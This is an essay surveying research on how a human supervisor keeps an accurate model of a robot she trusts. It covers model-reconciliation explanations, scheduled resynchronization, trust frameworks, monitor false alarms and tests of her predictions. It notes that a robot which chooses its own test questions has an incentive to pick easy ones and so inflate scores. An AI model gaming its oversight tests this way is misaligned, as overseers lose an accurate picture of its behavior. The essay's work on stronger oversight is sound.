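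Monitors also raise false alarms, so someone has to judge which alarms are real. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of faults and 2% of normal tasks. If 10 of 1,000 tasks have faults, 31% of its alarms are real. Suppose also that 90% of faults and 2% of normal tasks surprise a supervisor with an accurate model of the robot. When a flagged task surprises her, the probability of a fault rises to 95%. If her model is inaccurate and 20% of normal tasks surprise her, it rises only to 67%. These figures assume that her false alarms are independent of the monitor's. If both rely on an old map that shows a passage as blocked, both will flag the same harmless shortcut, and her agreement will add little evidence of a fault.

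## What a resynchronization should tell the supervisor

Telling a supervisor once that a passage is open can spare her dozens of surprises. After months of unexplained work, though, she is probably wrong about more than the passage. A resynchronization is a deliberate update of her model of the robot, $M_h^R$, to cover the differences that have built up over many tasks. Most research on robot explanations deals with the smaller task of justifying one plan at a time.

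### Explanation as a search

Planners call it model reconciliation when a robot explains a plan by changing the supervisor's model until the plan makes sense in it. Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a search. They break both models into small facts, such as "the passage is open" or "entering the passage requires a badge". A single edit either gives the supervisor a fact from the robot's model or removes a belief that the robot's model contradicts. An explanation ε is a set of edits after which no plan looks better to her than the robot's plan π:

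$$C(\pi, M_h^R + \varepsilon) = C^*(M_h^R + \varepsilon)$$

Here $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in model $M$. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits that achieves this. A program can find it by starting from the supervisor's model and trying one edit, then two, and so on.

For the coffee robot's shortcut, the supervisor's model needs only one edit, to show that the passage is open. But suppose she also doesn't know that the passage has a door that opens only with a badge, or that the robot carries a badge. Then the route she expects depends on which of the three facts she has learned.

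| Facts she has learned | Route she expects | Cost in her model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long route | 12 |
| The passage is open | Shortcut | 6 |
| The passage is open; the door needs a badge | Long route | 12 |
| The passage is open; the robot has a badge | Shortcut | 6 |
| All three | Shortcut | 6 |

The minimally complete explanation leaves out the door and the badge. If a colleague later mentions the door, the supervisor will conclude that the robot can't take the shortcut, because as far as she knows it has no badge. Her predictions of the robot will then be less accurate, even though what she learned about the door is true.

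A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest explanation that no further fact from the robot's model can overturn. Here it consists of the facts that the passage is open and that the robot has a badge. A supervisor who has heard both can learn about the door without changing her prediction. The program finds this explanation by starting from the robot's model and searching for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out, which here is only the fact about the door.

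Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Telling the user that the arm must be tucked in is enough to justify the robot's plan. But if she later learns that the torso must be low too, she will wonder why the robot doesn't crouch first, unless she also knows that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

### Why explaining one plan is not enough

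Suppose the robot's badge expires and it goes back to the long route. A supervisor who has heard only the minimal explanation expects the shortcut, so every trip seems to have a cost 6 units higher than necessary.

The monotonic explanation doesn't help her either. She knows the robot had a badge but not what the badge was for, so she expects the shortcut even if someone tells her the badge has expired. The explanation was designed to keep one plan looking sensible as she learned more, and it did, but she needs all three facts to make sense of both trips.

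Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues also note in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a minimal explanation of one plan can make a plan the robot explained earlier look wrong. They suggest monotonic explanations for long collaborations. These would not undermine one another, but each would still cover only the plan it was meant for.

A resynchronization should therefore start from a list of situations. The method could be extended to find the smallest set of edits that makes the robot's plan look optimal to the supervisor in every situation on the list. Ten ordinary coffee runs would require no more edits than one, but an expired badge or a wet floor might require another. The list should especially include rare and dangerous situations, because those are the ones the drivers in the cruise control studies forgot.

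The robot could also just report every difference between the two models. This needs no list, but it might burden the supervisor with many facts irrelevant to the robot's work.

### What people did with these explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested explanations of single plans in two studies, both using maps of a building after a disaster. In the first, 22 participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map to justify 12 routes. Those with no limit on corrections mostly corrected every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

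In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor and decided whether a route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly, including when it showed only that the route would work.

People can use a list of map corrections to judge a plan. But each map was a separate problem, so the study doesn't show whether explaining one route helps anyone judge the next. It also doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a bad plan, because every route participants saw was possible, even though they had been warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible one. The researchers left monotonic explanations out of the study.

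Participants often misjudged when they needed an explanation. They asked for one in about a third of the cases where the route was the best on their own map, and didn't ask in about 40% of the cases where it wasn't. A resynchronization that covered only what the supervisor asked about would miss many of her errors.

A resynchronization should include even facts that a supervisor could work out by watching, because she can draw the wrong conclusion from what she sees. Some participants in the first study suggested leaving such facts out.

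### In stages or during the work

A supervisor who has to absorb twenty corrections will find some sequences easier than others. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) proposes measuring the effort of an explanation by how much each new fact changes the plan the listener expects. One of the paper's measures adds up the changes in the cost of that plan.

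If the supervisor hears about the passage, then the door, then the badge, the cost of the route she expects goes from 12 to 6, back to 12 and down to 6 again, a total change of 18. Every other order gives a total change of only 6, so the order to avoid is the one where she hears the minimal explanation first and then learns about the door.

Zhang and Zakershahrak did not test this on people, but Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) did in *Order Matters*. They used explanations that participants gave in a scavenger hunt to learn which order people prefer, then checked the result in an escape room. People seemed to revise their plans as each fact arrived instead of waiting until the end. Explanations in the learned order led to better performance and less mental effort than two alternatives.

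Another option is to explain each part of a plan just before the robot carries it out. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover, without telling them about some of its limits, such as its small storage space. Participants had to mark which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable. The researchers had inserted two questionable actions at random.

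Only two actions were really questionable, but people who got a minimal explanation all at once questioned 7.3 on average. Those who got the relevant parts during the work questioned about 5, which raised the share of justified objections from about 28% to nearly 40%. People who got pieces of the minimal explanation at arbitrary moments did worst, questioning 8.8, so timing mattered more than length.

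These figures don't measure missed faults, because the researchers discarded the responses of people who failed to identify the two random actions. They discarded 10 to 12 of the 30 responses in each group. If missing those actions was the only reason for exclusion, explaining during the work reduced false alarms but did not help people catch faults.

The supervisor also has to be present to receive explanations the robot gives during the work. A supervisor who watches a quarter of the robot's tasks would miss most explanations unless the robot saved them for her.

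### Teaching by example

A resynchronization can also show the supervisor what the robot does and let her work out the rest. Sreedharan and colleagues describe methods for summarizing a robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Some select a few representative situations and show the robot's action in each.

The choice of examples matters more than their number. A supervisor who thinks it equally likely that a passage is open or that the robot pushes obstacles aside learns nothing about which is true from more trips through that passage. But suppose she sees the robot approach an obstacle that really is solid. The robot would go around it perhaps 10% of the time if it could push obstacles aside, and 90% of the time if it couldn't. If it goes around, the probability that it can't push obstacles aside rises from 50% to 90%.

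Solomon and colleagues' experiment on updated agents supports choosing examples this way, because people judged best on a board selected to bring out the differences.

Examples have their own weakness. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, most methods for selecting examples assume that the person understands the task correctly and can fill in the gaps. A supervisor who doesn't know about the door can watch the robot take the shortcut on Monday and the long route on Tuesday without learning why it changed routes. She also needs to be told about the door, and then the two trips are a useful illustration.

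### When the person can correct the robot

The methods so far bring the supervisor's model closer to the robot's, but recent proposals also update the robot's model with what the supervisor knows. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot begins with a complete model. The person can start a conversation by interrupting, and the robot can start one when the person does something it didn't predict. A language model then identifies which of them is missing which fact. The robot states any update, and the person repeats it back to confirm they understood.

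The process ends when the robot and supervisor can each predict the other's actions closely enough. This tests only whether they agree, and they can agree on something false. If the coffee robot and its supervisor both treat the laboratory as an ordinary corridor, they predict each other perfectly and have nothing to reconcile.

Moorman and colleagues propose to test their method on people and robots preparing a dinner party together, and to measure accuracy as well as agreement. But each side's initial facts would be incomplete but never wrong, and the correct model is defined as everything the two sides know between them. The experiment would therefore test how well they share information without testing how well they find errors.

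*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with errors in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of objects and possible actions and explains the difference. For example, the robot may not open a drawer because its model records the drawer as already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the robot's model.

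The researchers demonstrated this on the real robot and tested parts of it on 40 simulated episodes, running each three times. The explanations were correct in every case where the robot had failed to locate an object, but in only 79% of cases where an action was blocked for another reason. Some errors occurred because the robot's name for a kitchen cabinet was an IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary raised the 79% to 92%. The researchers have not yet run a user study, and they leave mismatched goals to future work.

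Letting the user overwrite the robot's model can introduce errors, because the user is sometimes wrong. A supervisor with an old map might wrongly tell the coffee robot that the passage is blocked, and the robot would lose a good shortcut. Besch and colleagues' system can check the camera image before it accepts a correction about a missing object, but it accepts a correction about something like an open drawer without checking.

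The system also responds only to questions. It can correct a robot that refuses to do something, but a supervisor who never noticed the robot crossing the laboratory would have no reason to ask about it.

### Teaching a fault as normal

One-way reconciliation usually assumes the robot's model is correct. Zhang and Zakershahrak state this assumption openly, reasoning that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have changed it. They add that an explanation may lead to an error report if someone discovers that the model is incorrect. But the person has to discover the error, since every edit in the search moves her model toward the robot's.

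The robot cuts through the sterile laboratory because its model doesn't mark the room as off limits. The minimally complete explanation is that the robot may enter the laboratory. Once the supervisor accepts this, the route scores 0 for explicability, the best possible score. The search has worked as designed, but the fault now looks like normal behavior to the supervisor.

The supervisor didn't know that the robot went through the laboratory, and she needs the explanation to predict that it will. But she may mistake a correct description of the robot for a correct description of the building's rules. What she learned about the robot belongs in her model of it, $M_h^R$, while the building's rules belong in her task model, $M_h^*$.

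Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, provide a way to keep the two apart. They define trust in terms of a "contract", meaning a standard that the robot's behavior should meet, which the person sets using $M_h^*$. The more likely she thinks it is that the robot will meet the contract, the more she trusts it. If she is unsure which model $M$ the robot has, that probability is

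$$P(\text{contract}) = \sum_{M} P(\text{contract} \mid M)\,P(M)$$

Suppose the contract is to deliver the coffee without entering the laboratory. The supervisor is 90% sure that the robot will avoid the laboratory, and if it does, it would meet the contract 95% of the time. A route through the laboratory always breaks the contract, so her trust is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

The same message can make the supervisor stop the robot or trust it more than ever, depending on which models she changes. If she learns that the robot always goes through the laboratory and she changes only $M_h^R$, her trust falls to zero, as it should. But if she also drops the rule against this from $M_h^*$, the contract is just to deliver the coffee, and her trust rises to 95%.

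Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the person's estimate of the robot's chance of meeting the contract matches the real chance. By that definition, her trust is appropriate in both cases, because the robot does deliver the coffee 95% of the time. The definition is useful only if the contract stays fixed while her beliefs about the robot change.

A resynchronization should therefore change what the supervisor believes about the robot without silently changing what she thinks it should do. Sometimes her view of what it should do needs to change too. The passage really is open, and she would be wrong to keep insisting on the long route. But she should make that change deliberately, using evidence that doesn't come from the robot's model.

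### How new beliefs affect trust

Zahedi and colleagues tested their framework on 123 people online. Participants read about a robot and a task, filled in a trust questionnaire, watched a video of the robot at work and filled in the questionnaire again. Each of the three scenarios had a good and a bad version, and about 20 people saw each version.

In one scenario, the robot either lifted a heavy block or failed to. In another, it was supposed to find the easiest way to put a purple block in a bowl, and it either took the accessible purple block or first cleared away two red blocks to reach another purple one. In the third, it helped either the participant's friend or the friend's rival win a block-stacking contest.

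Trust rose after all three good videos and fell sharply when the robot couldn't lift the block. But trust also rose when the robot put the block in the bowl the hard way, although participants knew it was supposed to choose the easy way. Trust fell only slightly when the robot helped the rival, and the change was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that people can give more weight to a robot's success than to its unwanted method. Trust rose after the inefficient video, which is moderately strong evidence of this (p = 0.02, though in a one-sided test in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction). The result for the rival is weaker because only 18 people saw that video, and the questions meant to measure trust in the robot's purpose were about faith that it would complete its task, not about whether it was on their side.

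The researchers also changed people's beliefs with a video, so the experiment doesn't show how a written explanation would affect trust. However, participants in the map study by Chakraborti and colleagues received written corrections, and most of them also reported that their trust grew. A supervisor who learns that her robot has been working in a way she never approved may well trust it more, simply because it finished the job and she now understands how.

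### What the message should contain

A careful resynchronization would report what the robot's model contains without presenting it as fact. For example, it would say "The robot's map treats the laboratory as an ordinary corridor," which is true whether or not the robot is allowed there. "The laboratory is an ordinary corridor" is a claim about the building, and someone other than the robot has to confirm it.

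Checking every fact this way would take too long, but a program could pick out the ones that matter most by looking for facts that, if added to $M_h^*$, would lead the supervisor to accept a plan she would otherwise reject. The list would include both the open passage and the laboratory. Somebody can check the passage by walking past it, but the laboratory is a question of permission, so the supervisor has to ask whoever runs it.

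The message should cover the robot's goals and the penalties it assigns to actions, as well as its map. The formal method treats these as facts like any other, so a robot could report that it assigns no extra penalty to entering the laboratory, even when its map marks the room as off limits. The supervisor would then know that correcting the map won't keep the robot out. But the explanation studies described here tested only differences in maps and in what a robot can do, so it isn't known how well people would understand a report about its goals.

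Such a report also has to match the model the robot plans with. Before Besch and colleagues added the dictionary, their system explained about a fifth of blocked actions incorrectly, even though it read the robot's own records. A supervisor who receives a wrong explanation like this will feel better informed but predict the robot no better than before.

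## When to resynchronize and how to check that it worked

A supervisor who trusts her robot is usually busy with other work, which each resynchronization interrupts. Holding sessions too often wastes her time, but if they are too rare, her model of the robot stays outdated for weeks. Any of four events could prompt a session.

| Trigger | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of tasks has passed | An estimate of how fast her beliefs go out of date | Changes come in bursts |
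| The robot receives an update | A record of what changed | The building changes, or she forgets something |
| The estimated gap between the two models passes a threshold | Evidence of what she believes | She rarely watches or intervenes |
| She predicts the robot wrongly | A prediction to compare with what the robot did | She isn't watching, or keeps her surprise to herself |

### A fixed schedule

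The best interval balances the cost of sessions against the cost of outdated beliefs. Suppose a session costs $E$ and corrects everything. A small share $c$ of the supervisor's correct beliefs then goes out of date during each task, so after $t$ tasks about $ct$ of her beliefs are outdated. If a completely outdated model would cost $h$ per task, and a partly outdated one costs proportionally less, she loses $hct$ on that task. Over $T$ tasks the losses add up to about $hcT^2/2$, and the average cost per task is

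$$\frac{E}{T} + \frac{hcT}{2}$$

A longer interval spreads the cost of a session over more tasks but lets more beliefs go out of date. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{hc}}$$

With the illustrative values $E = 10$, $h = 5$ and $c = 0.02$, the best interval is about 14 tasks. The estimates can be rough, because a value of $c$ that is four times too high only halves the interval, and halving or doubling the interval raises the average cost by only 25%.

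The formula assumes that only sessions correct the supervisor's beliefs. If watching a task also has a 0.3 probability of correcting an outdated belief, as in the earlier illustration, the best interval between sessions depends on how much she watches.

| Share of tasks she watches | Best interval | Cost per task with sessions | Long-run cost per task without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 tasks | 1.3 | 5.0 |
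| 5% | 17 tasks | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 23.3% | 30 to 40 tasks | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 72.1% | No sessions | – | 0.4 |

(The top row gives 16 rather than 14 because fewer correct beliefs are left to go out of date as time passes.)

A schedule is therefore most useful for a supervisor who has almost stopped watching. One who watches most tasks corrects her beliefs so quickly that a session is never worth holding. But watching can't correct her beliefs about situations that never come up, such as a wet floor, so the top row still applies to those. An attentive supervisor might need sessions only about rare situations.

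### After an update

A software update could arrive the day after a scheduled session and make many beliefs outdated at once. If it affects a share $u$ of the supervisor's beliefs and $S$ tasks remain before the next session, waiting costs about $huS$. An extra session is worthwhile if

$$h\,u\,S > E$$

With the numbers above, an update that makes a fifth of the supervisor's beliefs outdated causes a loss of 1 per task, so an extra session is worthwhile if more than ten tasks remain.

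Developers can estimate $u$ without asking the supervisor anything by running the old and new versions in simulation on the same situations and counting how often their behavior differs. The old version should be the one she last learned about, because ten small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them would justify a session alone. Waiting for her to notice the difference herself would be risky, since people in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues often misjudged an updated agent after watching it on a familiar board.

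A robot that learns on the job has no update date, so its developers would have to repeat the comparison regularly. Simulation also can't reveal that the supervisor has forgotten something.

### When the robot estimates the gap

A robot could instead infer what its supervisor believes and explain itself when her beliefs seem to differ too much from its own model. Gao, Gong and colleagues built a system like this for a video game in which a person and a robot make apple juice together (*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, 2020).

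The robot has a plan that divides the steps, such as fetching and slicing apples, between itself and the person. Its software compares the person's movements with the movements each possible plan would produce. It uses this comparison and the explanations already given to estimate the probability that the person is following the robot's plan. If the probability falls below a threshold, the robot states the current goal and next action for both of them and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after the action.

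Gao and colleagues tested the system on 29 people from a university subject pool, who each made two orders of juice with the robot. One group received the explanations based on mind modeling, another received an explanation after 9.3 seconds of inactivity, and a control group received none. The first group completed the first order faster than the control group (p = 0.044). On the second order the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.658), probably because people had learned the task by doing it once. The first group also rated the robot as more helpful than either of the other groups did.

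The evidence on speed is weak. A test across all three groups found no significant difference even on the first order (p = 0.152), which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.044. If the overall difference is that small, no two groups could differ with a two-sided p-value below about 0.05, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. But the researchers excluded two control participants who got lost and never finished, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. Either way, the explanations told people how to do their own part of the job, and nobody had to predict what the robot would do.

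The juice makers also gave the software many actions to draw inferences from, since even a perfect player takes 62 actions to finish the task. A supervisor who labels pictures while the robot works gives it almost no evidence except an occasional stop. Suppose the robot takes routes that would surprise someone with an outdated model, and that when the supervisor is watching, she stops it 30% of the time if her model is outdated and 2% of the time if it is accurate. The robot starts out 50% sure that her model is outdated and then completes ten tasks without a stop. If she watched all ten, the probability falls to 3%. If she watches 23.3% of tasks, it falls only to 34%, and if she watches 5%, to 46%. A robot that wrongly assumed she was always watching would conclude from the lack of stops that her model was accurate.

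The robot could also ask the supervisor. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) gives the example of a robot that asks a question to find out which drink a person has chosen. The paper also allows for a person who doesn't trust the robot and so doesn't adopt the belief it explains. A supervisor who trusts the robot is more likely to adopt that belief too readily.

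Elapsed time can partly replace evidence about the supervisor's beliefs. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, describe software that records each fact a robot has explained to a user and when. It estimates the probability that the user still knows the fact after time $t$ as

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the rate of forgetting. If a user has a 50% chance of remembering a fact after 30 days, the formula gives 85% after a week and 12.5% after 90 days.

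The software uses these estimates to shorten an explanation when the user probably knows part of it already. A robot could also use them to repeat a fact once the estimated probability that the user still knows it drops below, say, 50%, which would give each fact its own schedule. In simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, the best version of the software shortened explanations only when the user had related knowledge. The simulations don't show whether people forget at the assumed rate, and a fact may no longer be true even if the user remembers it.

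Any such estimate depends on a model of the person, and that model can go out of date too. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies of robots designed to influence people. The methods assumed that people always respond to the same robot behavior in the same way, and they worked over a handful of interactions but failed as people adapted. Similarly, a robot that learned in January how often its supervisor stops it when surprised may overestimate her understanding in June, when she has grown used to surprises and stops it less often.

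### When a prediction fails

People are most receptive to an explanation when something has surprised them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) found that people wanted a robot that helps clean a kitchen to explain itself in surprising situations. Participants preferred short explanations that stated the robot's intention and the circumstances behind its decision. The paper proposes an algorithm that identifies surprising actions, so the robot can explain them without waiting for a question.

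The robot arm that Besch and colleagues built waits for the user to ask a question, so it doesn't need to store a model of the user. Most questions need only a single answer, not a whole resynchronization session. Besch and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the current scene, such as whether the robot has detected a particular cup, from disagreements about what the robot can do in general, such as whether it can cut an apple. A wrong belief about the robot's general abilities affects many predictions, so it is a better reason to resynchronize than a wrong belief about the current scene.

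One wrong prediction may be bad luck. Suppose the supervisor answers five questions and gets a resynchronization session if she misses at least two. If her true accuracy is 90%, she gets an unnecessary session 8% of the time. If her accuracy has fallen to 60%, she gets the session she needs 66% of the time. More questions would reduce both unnecessary and missed sessions.

Surprise is a poor trigger for resynchronizing when a supervisor watches one task in twenty, because she misses 95% of the odd routes. Even people who see a surprising route often don't ask about it, as in the map study by Chakraborti and colleagues. A more reliable method would be to ask her before some tasks which way the robot will go, then compare her answer with the recorded route. Answering takes her a few seconds, and she can go back to her pictures while the robot works.

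### A planner that tracks the gap as well as trust

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues designed a planner, the software that chooses the robot's plans, which uses none of these triggers because it tracks only how much the supervisor trusts the robot. For each task, the robot can build trust with an explicable plan or save effort with its optimal one. The planner divides trust into levels. At the highest level, trust can't rise any further and the supervisor seldom watches, so an explanation usually isn't worth the effort. In a simulated Mars mission that Zahedi (2023) describes in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, the robot chose explicable plans at the three lower levels of trust and its optimal plan at the highest.

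The planner could also keep track of $g$, the number of tasks since the last resynchronization. An unexplained task would cost an extra $hcg$ and increase $g$ by one, while a session would cost $E$ and reset $g$ to zero. If trust stays at its highest level, the lowest future cost that the robot can achieve is

$$V(g) = \min\{\,hcg + \gamma V(g+1),\; E + \gamma V(1)\,\}$$

The left-hand option is to carry on without explaining, and the right-hand option is to hold a session before the next task. Here γ is the weight the planner gives the next task's costs relative to the current task's. If γ is close to 1, the robot's trade-off is the same as the schedule's, and the robot explains itself about every 14 tasks, even at full trust.

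A shortsighted planner would still never explain. Zahedi used a γ of 0.5 in one set of tests. At that value, even a completely outdated model adds a penalty of 5 now, 2.5 on the next task, 1.25 on the one after that and so on, for a total of 10. A session also carries a penalty of 10, and because it can't keep her model perfect forever, it always adds more penalty than it prevents.

The extension also requires a reason for $h$ to be greater than zero. Zahedi assumes the robot's model is correct, so a supervisor who no longer understands the robot has no faults to miss. She acknowledges that this assumption can fail and suggests a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves. The same penalty could be used to set $h$, because a supervisor with an outdated model is less likely to recognize a fault.

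Researchers have published parts of such a planner. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) treats a person's understanding of the robot as something that changes during a plan. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) tracks a person's trust and workload and varies how much information the machine provides. It infers both states from how often people follow the machine's recommendations and how quickly they respond. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning method that keeps the robot's actual situation separate from what the person believes about it, and calculates how an explanation would change the person's expectations. None of the three combines trust with a gap in the person's understanding that grows while the robot says nothing.

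### Testing the supervisor's predictions

To check whether a session worked, a tester can question the supervisor before the session, right after it and some weeks later, asking her each time to predict the robot's behavior. Some questions should cover situations the session left out, to show whether she can apply what she learned.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses prediction tests during the teaching itself. In its example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud equals its penalty for three moves, so it will make a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, but not a detour of four. Someone who has seen only the short detour may wrongly expect the robot to take the long one too. The system shows examples of both situations and then asks the person to predict the robot's route on a new map. If the answer is wrong,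 it shows the correct route, gives another example and tests the person again.

This approach reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret here is how much worse the person's predicted route would be for the robot than its best route. Lee and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a preselected sequence of examples improved people's understanding of later ideas but worsened their understanding of earlier ones. Nobody would have noticed that decline during the lesson without tests along the way.

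People may remember more about a robot if they also correct its mistakes and explain their reasoning aloud. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found evidence for this after showing participants a robot behaving as it normally wouldn't and having them change its actions to match its real behavior. But in that study, a wrong action meant one the robot would not take, whether or not anyone would object to it. A supervisor could pass such a test and still accept a trip through the sterile laboratory. A full test should therefore also include recordings of real faults, and the supervisor should be asked whether she would stop the robot.

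In both studies the teaching system supplied the tests, which is reasonable during a lesson but not for judging whether the lesson worked. Suppose a supervisor predicts the robot correctly in 95% of ordinary situations and 40% of rare ones. She scores about 90% on a test with 18 ordinary questions and two rare ones, but about 68% on one with ten of each. If the robot chooses the questions and its designers reward it for high scores, it has an incentive to choose ordinary ones. Someone else should write the test and take the correct answers from records of what the robot did, because the robot's explanations may be wrong.

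A 20-question test is also rather short. If the supervisor gets 12 right before a session and 18 right afterward, the difference could still be due to chance (p is about 0.06). With 40 questions each time, the same rise in the percentage correct would be much harder to attribute to chance. Taking the first test can also raise the score on the second, so a comparison group should take both tests without the session.

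None of the experiments described here repeated a resynchronization at intervals with people who already trusted a robot, so the four triggers and the interval formula remain proposals. A study could test them by giving several groups the same robot for a few months, with a different trigger for each group and a control group that gets no sessions, and then comparing the groups' predictions and the faults they catch.

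### Pilots and baggage screeners

Airlines already retrain people who supervise reliable machines. Pilots regularly return to a simulator to practice emergencies they may never meet in flight, and an examiner assesses them. This resembles a scheduled resynchronization that focuses on rare situations and uses an independent tester.

Pilot training is a less useful guide to how often a supervisor should resynchronize and what she should cover. Regulators set common intervals for large groups of pilots, but the best interval for a supervisor depends on how fast her robot changes and how much she watches it. Pilots also practice what to do themselves, while the coffee supervisor mainly needs to know what the robot will do. Training doesn't guarantee an accurate model, either. In the simulator study by Sarter and Woods, most of the pilots left out a necessary step for aborting a takeoff.

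A laboratory could test supervisors during normal work the way airports test security screeners. Some X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. A robot's display could occasionally show a simulated trip through the laboratory. Similarly, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a dangerous command.

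Such a test measures how likely the supervisor is to catch a fault, which a questionnaire can't do. If the display also records whether she was looking, the tester can tell whether she missed the fault because she wasn't watching or because she didn't recognize it.

Simulated faults can also make surprises more worth responding to. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks and 10 faults, only 4% of surprises came from faults when the supervisor's model was inaccurate. If a tester turned 40 of the normal tasks into simulated faults, about 19% of the supervisor's surprises would come from real or simulated faults. But four out of five faults would then be tests, and she might dismiss a real one as another test.

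Screeners have to look at every bag, while the coffee supervisor may never see most of the tests. A screener can also recognize a gun as a threat without predicting how a machine behaves, because guns are forbidden in any passenger's hand luggage. The closest equivalent for the supervisor is the robot taking a trip through the laboratory, which she can recognize as a fault just by knowing the rule against it. We would learn less from test images about faults that she can recognize only by knowing what the robot normally does, such as an unusually long stop in a corridor where it is allowed to be.
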